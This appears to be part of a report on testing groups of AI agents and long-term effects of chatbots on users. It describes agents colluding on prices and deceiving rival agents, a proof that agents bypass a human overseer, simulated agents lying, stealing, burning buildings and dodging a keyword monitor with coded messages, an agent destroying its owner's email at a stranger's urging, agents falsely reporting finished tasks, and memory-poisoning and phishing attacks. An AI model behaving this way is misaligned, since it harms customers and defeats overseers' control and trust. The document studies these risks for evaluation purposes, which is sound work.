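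High prices alone do not show why agents keep them high. An agent might fear that a price cut would start a price war, or it might never try a lower price. The notes suggested fear of a price war: of the 239 sentences that mentioned one, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. But a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its choice, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes had any effect.

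The researchers returned each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and compared the next price with the one in the original run. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, or roughly 4–5% of a monopolist's markup. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which might have raised prices by itself. But when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting the rival and erased the notes in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentences mattered.

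This is good evidence that worry about price wars contributes to high prices, but that worry does not explain most of the effect. Even the lower-priced runs were about 0.22 above the competitive price. The agents also did not retaliate strongly. With the profit-focused instructions, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of only about 0.01 in the next period, and the response was even weaker with the other instructions. "Collusion" here means prices above the competitive level that nobody designed the agents to reach, whereas a court might require an actual agreement.

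The main result held when demand changed randomly, when the products differed in quality and when the two agents had different instructions. In the last case, the agent whose instructions mentioned lower prices earned more than its rival. Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference, although economic theory predicts that impatient sellers will find it harder to keep prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions, and prices averaged 1.79.

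A single-turn test would have been misleading. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4's answer to whether it would lead a merchant into collusion was no. A merchant could ask in good faith, believe that answer and still end up overcharging customers.

High prices last most easily in markets with two sellers. Ghaemi reports in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that silent coordination weakens with three or four sellers and becomes hard to sustain with five or more. The number of sellers probably protects buyers less when the sellers can talk, since a private channel led to agreements almost at once in Anthropic's games, which had up to eight sellers. The manufacturer has twelve suppliers with sales agents, but it should also count the suppliers of each item, because if only two of them sell bearings, it faces a two-seller market for bearings.

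### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, the testing company Andon Labs' competitive version of Vending-Bench, gives agents more ways to cooperate and cheat. The agents share one location for a simulated year and can email one another, trade and transfer money. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which vending machine.

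GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 took part in that round, each buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Sol attempted collusion, the others accepted, and Sol then deceived them, so a single label does not describe the episode well. A broken cartel may even help customers if it sets off a round of price cuts. Testers should therefore separately record proposals, agreements, how long sellers kept to them and what customers paid.

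In the Arena, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead gives Opus 5 the highest balance, at $11,182, but that figure comes from the solo version of the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the solo score is an average of five runs per model. The mistake matters because the solo score is the baseline for the Arena result. Opus 5 made about 37% less in the Arena, but having to share customers could explain the drop even if the agent did nothing wrong.

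Cartels have appeared with several models. Futurism reported one formed by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion in a later round against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted with the other agents much more. A tester could check this by reporting collusion proposals per hundred messages, which better reflects the model's propensity to collude, as well as cartels per run, which better reflects what customers would face.

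The instructions also push the agents towards ruthless behaviour. The profile *Andon Labs* describes a system prompt, used in one model's test, that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. The results are therefore useful evidence of what models do under heavy pressure to make money, but the rate at which agents form cartels in the Arena does not predict the rate among shops that give their agents milder instructions.

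Training affects this behaviour too. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced lying, cartels and threats in the Arena to business training and to training that made Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. But Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of Andon Labs' 12 other simulations, so a fix that works in one simulated market may not work in another.

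### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often does not compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. Part of the argument does not depend on experiments. Two agents whose owners have clashing interests can come into conflict even if both are perfectly loyal. An attacker who divides a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests can also spread them across several agents, so that a monitor that reads one agent's work at a time misses the goal.

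Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a version of the claim for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. They start with one agent that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how valuable the action is. The human knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Suppose the agent's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. The agent then prefers to wait when

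|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An uncertain agent waits because the human's knowledge is useful. A confident agent, or one with an erratic overseer, does not.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. For each combination of choices, the table lists the value agent 1 expects, followed by the value agent 2 expects. It leaves out scrapping a campaign, which is always worse for the agent that does it.

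| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 waited, but since agent 1 launches, agent 2 launches too. Both bypass the manager, and both can expect to do worse than if they had both waited. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign.

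Once agent 2 launches, agent 1 has to consider only what its own campaign adds. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the two campaigns on their own, this is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). Its expected value is 0.38, which is lower than 0.48. But the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.32, so the limit for waiting has fallen from 0.5 to 0.16. Because 0.38 is above the new limit, agent 1 is now too confident to wait. The estimates don't need to be this close to the original limit. Launching together remains a stable outcome whenever each agent values its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's equally far below zero.

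Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility does compose when the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values. The other agents' contributions cancel out of every comparison, so agents that would wait alone also wait together, however many there are. But the result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from that sum. For example, if running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.4 would stop waiting once the other launched.

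The proof shows that safety can fail to compose, but it does not show how often this happens. In the model, two agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and can override the manager. Communication might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence agents for which the stable outcomes are that both wait or both act, so a credible promise to wait could be enough to keep both waiting. Such a promise would not be enough for the advertising agents, because agent 1 would still gain slightly by launching after agent 2 had promised to wait. The manager could remove the problem by making it technically impossible to launch without approval.

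The experimental evidence is mixed. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. The hidden-profile results also support the argument, at least for the weaker models. But Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how bad ideas spread from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Mythos 5 did well in groups on the hidden-profile task and usually reached a truce over the shared software.

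Anthropic's search for software flaws is the clearest case of a group doing at least as well as separate agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and check one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two approaches did about equally well.

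This result shows that agents can work together without becoming less effective, but it is not evidence that groups are safe. An attacker could use the same ability. Only 12 of the vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the group found many that the separate agents had missed, and a risk estimate based only on separate agents could be too low. Anderson adds that coordination probably helps real attacks more than it helped this search, since attackers can act in parallel before defenders respond.

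The proof and the experiments show that passing individual tests is not enough to approve a group of agents, though they don't justify assuming that a group will be worse than its members. The software company would need to test agents together if they share a budget, a supplier or a server. It could skip the group test where the agents' effects simply add up, as when two purchasing agents buy unrelated goods from separate budgets.

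### What the published tests cover

One literature search, covering work up to about early 2025, found 32 papers that tested groups of language-model agents. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination and about half measured conflict, with some measuring more than one type of failure. Only five measured collusion, and all five used hidden-role party games, such as Avalon and Werewolf, or team word-guessing games.

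Party games are easy to score, and they can show whether an agent is able to keep a secret or coordinate with a hidden partner. They provide little evidence about whether it would collude in a market, because the rules require players to deceive one another. They therefore measure capability more than propensity. Few of the 32 papers dealt with the dangers listed in developers' safety frameworks. Three covered persuasion, one autonomous operation and one AI research.

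The counts are rough. One person did the search and sorted the papers, often from their abstracts. A language model had first cut 500 search results to 85, and the check on its screening covered only 30 papers. The search also missed relevant work, such as the pricing study by Fish and colleagues, which tests for collusion without using a party game and whose first version dates from January 2024. Economists may not call such an experiment a "multi-agent evaluation", so a search for those words can miss it.

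Researchers have since filled part of the gap. Vending-Bench Arena and Anthropic's pricing game test for collusion in markets, and *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion in systems whose agents are supposed to cooperate. Ghaemi's survey collects further market studies, including one in which agents divided up the products so that each agent had a near-monopoly on its share.

The safety reports that developers publish with new models, called system cards, have changed less. Anderson found in August 2026 that the only multi-agent test in them was Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

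## Running groups of agents for days or weeks

Anthropic ran its rival agents together for four hours and its software swarms for twelve. A dispute can start and end in that time, but runs this short can't show how it affects what the agents do a week later.

Suppose a sales agent falsely tells the purchasing agent that a rival supplier is about to go bankrupt. The purchasing agent writes this in its file and stops ordering from the rival. Two weeks later, it repeats the claim as fact to another supplier's agent. After a month, several agents routinely avoid the rival, and a reviewer who reads only that week's messages finds no reason for it. A test can catch this only if the agents keep their memories and the run lasts long enough for the habit to spread and the rival's orders to disappear.

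### Five worlds for fifteen days

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. They work for Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agent systems. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to be in the town hall to vote on a law. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships, and it dies if it runs out of energy. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents have tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings.

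The five worlds differed only in the models that ran the agents. Four worlds used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The percentages below are the share of an agent's actions that were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Alive at the end, own world | Violations, own world | Violations, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
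| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

All the agents in the Grok world were dead within four days. The Gemini agents survived, but committed crimes at a steady rate throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents did little harm and died anyway. An agent could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and this world never voted, so they must have run out of energy. A score that counted only crimes would have placed it close to the Claude world, where agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution. (Of those votes, 98% were in favour, which the study's own scale classes as rubber-stamping.)

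Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the record of their credits, the town's currency, and confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude world, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits told its neighbours that it had none left and would shut down. The rules prohibited deception, so the 0% in the table does not mean that these agents kept all the rules.

The credit records also helped confirm which messages were deceptive. A language model grader had flagged 28 in the mixed world, but only 12 were confirmed, and some of the others were truthful reports of theft. In the Grok world, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, yet only two vote trades went through across all five worlds. In a test of the purchasing agent, a grader that reads only the messages could make the same mistakes, so the company should check the messages against orders and payments.

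### Agents in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues report that agents which followed the rules when every agent ran the same model broke them in a world with several models. They call this normative drift and argue that testing a model in isolation is not enough to certify it as safe.

In the mixed world, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, a punch and two thefts. Neither had a confirmed deception, although two agents would have produced three or four at the all-Claude world's rate. So the Claude agents were very slightly more violent in the mixed world than in the all-Claude world, and possibly more honest.

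The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. At the rate in their own world, the three of them would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed world, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues attribute this drop to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". The first description is right by number of agents, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. A third Gemini agent committed only three, so the model alone does not explain the behaviour either.

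Grok agents may simply fight back when attacked, and they may have had fewer attackers in the mixed world. A tester could check this by surrounding them with scripted residents who never fight and never mention the rules. If the Grok agents stayed peaceful there too, a norm would not be needed to explain the difference.

Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed restraint, but Euronews (2026) reports that it levelled off once seven of the ten agents had died. Fewer agents would commit fewer crimes whatever their norms. (Euronews gives a total of 352 crimes, against 237 in the study's own breakdown by agent.)

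### Three attacks and their delayed effects

Emergence World 2 began on 29 June 2026 and ran for 16 days with newer models. *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (Qubit, a Hungarian news site, 2026) describes eight worlds of ten agents, seven with a single model and one mixed. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven worlds, probably leaving out the mixed one.

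This time the researchers disturbed every world in three ways:

- **Day 4, phishing:** messages led agents to a page that promised free credits and supplied code for them to run.
- **Day 10, false news:** a forged town hall circular warned that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the agents down.
- **Day 13, a privacy leak:** a search tool, openly described as the product of a hack, let agents read one another's private notes.

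No world resisted all three, according to Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*.

In the Gemini world, one agent identified the phishing within minutes and the others received a warning, but all ten still came into contact with the attack. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent found the malicious address in an old message and tried to open it again. The page was offline by then, so the attempt did no harm, but a tester who had checked just after the campaign ended could have concluded that the attack was over.

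One Gemini agent used code from the page to raise its own bank balance, and three days later it burned down the bank. It said the fire would make the system create new money, an idea the page had more or less suggested. In the Mistral world, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. Traces of the attack remained in every world.

Corrections did not last as well. In the DeepSeek world, agents established within 2 hours 45 minutes that no shutdown law existed. Over the next five days, agents treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, and 56 of these came from the agent that had published the correction. If a tester had asked that agent about the law on day 10, it would probably have answered correctly, and the test would have missed the later behaviour.

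Each world also developed its own vocabulary, usually when one agent introduced a phrase and the others picked it up within days. In the GPT world, "clean null" meant that somebody had checked and found nothing. Such shorthand is harmless and even useful, but a grader who sees only the last day's messages may misread it. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports a more troubling case. When a rule barred agents in the Claude world from contacting outsiders, they stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded messages, which a monitor searching for that word would have recorded as an improvement.

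It is hard to say how much of this the attacks caused. Gemini agents in the first study burned down buildings without any phishing, so the bank might have burned anyway. The agent's stated reason suggests that the page was the cause but does not prove it. The false news also reached worlds that still contained the remains of the phishing, so its effect is difficult to isolate.

### Researchers probing live agents

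In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used real people and working software instead of a simulated town. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord, and could change its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to break them.

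In the first of eleven case studies, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after she had pressed it repeatedly and twice approved a reset of its email account, it carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. This happened on 7 February, five days after the conversation began. Ash had damaged its owner's system to satisfy someone with no authority over it, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

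Other agents disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities or used up computing resources without limit. Some passed unsafe practices to other agents. Several reported that they had finished a task when the machine's state showed they had not.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one clear example. They did not try to estimate how often the failures occur. The project's web page (Shapira, 2026) lists ten vulnerabilities and six safe behaviours, but these are counts of types, so 10 out of 16 is not a failure rate. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, so a well-configured agent should do better. The purchasing agent cannot fully follow that advice, though, because suppliers have to be able to write to it.

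The agents also worked independently for much less than the full two weeks of the test. People started most of their actions, and they rarely scheduled work for themselves. Scheduled jobs often failed until a software update on 10 February, so the system changed partway through the test.

### Separating causes from drama

Emergence AI concludes that safety should depend on the software around the agents rather than the agents' judgement. Qubit points out that the company sells business services built on this idea. This commercial interest does not make the conclusion wrong, and the company released the prompts and logs of the first study for others to examine. Still, a rerun by a team without such an interest would be more convincing.

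The simulated town also encourages extreme behavior. It offers an arson tool, and in the second study an agent that spent 24 hours without credits faced permanent deletion. Few companies would give a purchasing agent such a tool or threaten it with deletion, so the crime rates cannot predict how such an agent would behave. The choice of models also limits the findings, because Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions to keep costs down and developers have since released newer ones.

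One mechanism, in which an agent stores harmful text and acts on it later, is more likely to carry over, and controlled experiments support it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents began with memories of an ordinary working week and then received a malicious email or calendar invitation. They saved the harmful content in 98% of cases on average. When a harmless request later gave them an opportunity to use it, they acted on it in about 60% of cases. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) uses another helpful design, testing the effect of misleading content both immediately and in later sessions while keeping the model the same.

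The software company could use these ideas in its simulated market. It runs the market for a week, saves the state and continues from three copies:

1. In the first copy, a forged notice changes a supplier's bank details.
2. In the control copy, a harmless notice arrives at the same moment.
3. In the clean-up copy, the forged notice arrives and the company deletes it from the purchasing agent's memory the next day.

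If wrong payments appear in the first copy but not in the control, the notice probably caused them. If they also appear weeks later in the clean-up copy, the false details must have survived somewhere else, perhaps in another agent's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed on harmful goals through shared files after researchers disabled their memory tool.

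As in the four-week test, the company should start from several different histories, say five opening weeks. If the attacked copy made wrong payments from all five starts and the control made none, luck would be a poor explanation. If each copy were equally likely to do better from any given start, the control would do better from all five only once in 32 attempts.

The software company should also decide what to count before the first run, and publish every run. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their five setups several times but reported only one "representative" run of each. They found the broad pattern consistent, but readers cannot see how much the numbers varied. They also counted 18 deceptions in the Claude world, leaving out 11 that agents had declared to be experiments, which would have raised the total to 29. Similarly, an agent at the software company might send one cent to a suspicious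 account to test it, and the company should decide beforehand whether that counts as a wrong payment.

### How long to run

The length of the run should depend on when the stored information is likely to matter again. Emergence World 2 lasted 16 days, but the privacy leak happened on day 13, which left only about three days to observe its effects. An effect that took a week to appear could have been seen after the phishing but not after the leak.

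The forged bank details matter only when the purchasing agent next pays that supplier. If the agent makes two purchases each working day, spread evenly at random over forty suppliers, the chance that it will buy from this supplier is only about 10% within two days. The chance rises to 40% within two working weeks and reaches 95% after about twelve weeks. If the agent acts on the false details only 60% of the time, as in the memory experiment, the company needs about twenty weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment.

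A twelve-week run is affordable with a simulated clock. At fifty steps a day and €0.10 a step, the purchasing agent would cost about €300 per run, though a dozen live sales agents would add much more. A test with human participants has to run in real time.

The company could also prompt a payment itself by ordering from the affected supplier. It would be better to place the order in copies of the market saved one day, one week, four weeks and twelve weeks after the forged notice, which leaves the main run undisturbed. Ordering only straight after the notice would be quicker, but it would not show whether the false details fade as the agent condenses its notes or spread as it repeats them. If the agent pays the wrong account in as many copies after twelve weeks as after one day, the false details are not fading, and the company needs either a longer run or a way to remove them.

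## Measuring effects on people over long conversations and months of use

The software company can restart a copy of its simulated market from any week, but it cannot do that with people. If a customer's buyers stop negotiating because the purchasing agent does it for them, nobody can go back six months and see how well they would have negotiated without it. Nor can anyone see how a person who has discussed a failing marriage with a chatbot every evening since spring would have fared without the chatbot.

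Assessors can simulate users, study records of real conversations, or run trials that follow people for weeks or months. Simulation is the cheapest and least realistic method, and trials are usually the most expensive.

### Conversations with simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person with a goal. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used simulated users to study what happens when people explain a task bit by bit. They took 600 instructions from single-turn tests and split each into pieces. One is a math problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long the boy needs, then adds the other facts, at most one per turn. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting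 will probably give three.

The 15 models scored 39% lower on average in the split conversations than when they received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score. The split version even gave the models an advantage, since they could try again after a wrong answer.

Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to separate a model's aptitude (its score in its best runs) from its unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). When models received an instruction in parts over several turns instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. Good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but they guessed at missing details early and then relied on their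 guesses. This happened even in two-turn conversations. Restating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored when given the whole instruction at once.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a loss of ability, and report a method that significantly reduces it. The two papers disagree less than it seems, since the first also found most of the ability intact. The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, so the 39% is a poor guide to current ones. But the comparison is cheap to repeat, since more than 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000.

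Simulated users can also help testers look for harmful behaviour. Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher briefly describes a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out over many turns, playing the user and simulating any tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and cooperation with harmful requests.

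For example, the auditor could play a man who suspects his colleagues of spying on him and offers a little more "evidence" each turn. The judge would record whether the tested model starts to agree with him, and when. The researcher could then repeat the scenario with the man presenting all his evidence at once, to see whether the gradual approach matters.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations look less like tests. In May 2026, Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, took over the tool's development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

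Even with better scenarios, a simulated conversation can't show harm to a user, because the auditor is playing that role. No person is there to start believing in the conspiracy or stop calling friends. Petri can measure how readily a model flatters a user, but not how months of flattery affect someone.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely simulated users resemble real people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. They replaced its simulated customers with 451 people, kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

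The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave most of their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without complaint, whereas real people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulators resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek scored 88 for how it reacted to errors but only 45 for its style of communication. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The people in the study were paid participants acting out invented bookings, so a customer about to miss a real flight might resemble the simulators even less.

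A simulator can also make a test too hard. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user had to spread the details over as many turns as possible. They concede that this can seem unrealistic and adversarial, but they think real conversations would go worse, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply all the facts. A tester can check this by running a hundred of the conversations with people and comparing the results.

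*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when testers compare assistants. This is compatible with the τ-bench results. A simulator that makes every assistant look ten points better will still rank them correctly, but a company that relies on it will underestimate how many of its customers will fail to get a refund.

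### What records of real conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for "situational disempowerment" in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They used a tool that gives researchers summaries instead of users' own text. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements or act on their values.

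Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also counts conversations with signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message that Claude wrote.

| Type | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
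| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The rate for beliefs is about one conversation in 1,300, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The risk is concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of conversations, so an overall average understates the risk in personal ones.

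Claude Opus 4.5 did the rating, and in a check more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" is within one level of everything except "none". An earlier screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The rates are probably accurate enough to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a hundred. Sharma and colleagues do not present them as precise.

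The trend comes from a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain the rise, which also occurred within those subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about bad code. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 3% to 3.75%, although users are no worse off.

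Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that could disempower them. This held even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Developers therefore can't rely on ratings to reveal harms that users haven't noticed.

The records also can't show most of what happens later. The researchers judged each conversation separately, so if a man opens a new chat every evening to ask how to answer his sister, they might see a hundred mild cases and miss the dependence. If he sends a message that ends the relationship, he has little reason to tell Claude afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound.

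A transcript can't prove that Claude caused a belief, because the user may have held it for years. With users' consent, researchers could link each person's conversations over several months and see more of the pattern, but they still wouldn't know how that person would have fared without a chatbot.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Repeated surveys have the same weakness. PsyPost describes one that questioned people every four months. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. The researchers allowed for events such as breakups and house moves, but something they did not measure could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use. Random assignment deals with this problem if researchers randomise the thing whose effect they want to measure.

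*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. An early version of the paper suggested that voice chatbots at first reduced loneliness, but the revised version reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

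People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot with or without a voice, but they decided how long to talk to it. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

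Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people are better off without one. Tracking users over time does not replace comparing them with people who don't have the product. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with a wellbeing app became less lonely over a semester, but so did students without it. The app group improved faster, which is evidence that the app helped. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole improvement, though part of it probably came from students settling in.

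Newer trials include a control group without a chatbot, and the results seem to conflict. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment on 12,365 French adults from CESifo, an economic research network. Half held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no simple overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

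Sample size may explain much of the conflict. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison will miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, and smaller effects more often. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people per group. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a large average effect, but not against a small one.

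The control groups also differed. The companion trial's control group played word games every day, so both groups gave up some time. In the French experiment, only the chatbot group had a new daily task, so some of its loneliness could have come from spending less time with friends. The choice of alternative to a chatbot can also affect the result. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students wrote to a chatbot, to another person or in a journal. Texting a human stranger was better for loneliness than texting the chatbot.

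In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead removed AI from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small change that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. This group also met more people face to face, but showed no significant change in mood, general wellbeing or working time.

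About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. An analysis of conversation records would probably miss this effect, because any harm would come from the user not asking a colleague, and there is nothing wrong with the conversation in which ChatGPT fixes a spreadsheet.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, while daily use made no difference to the benefit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomise when people started using ChatGPT, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

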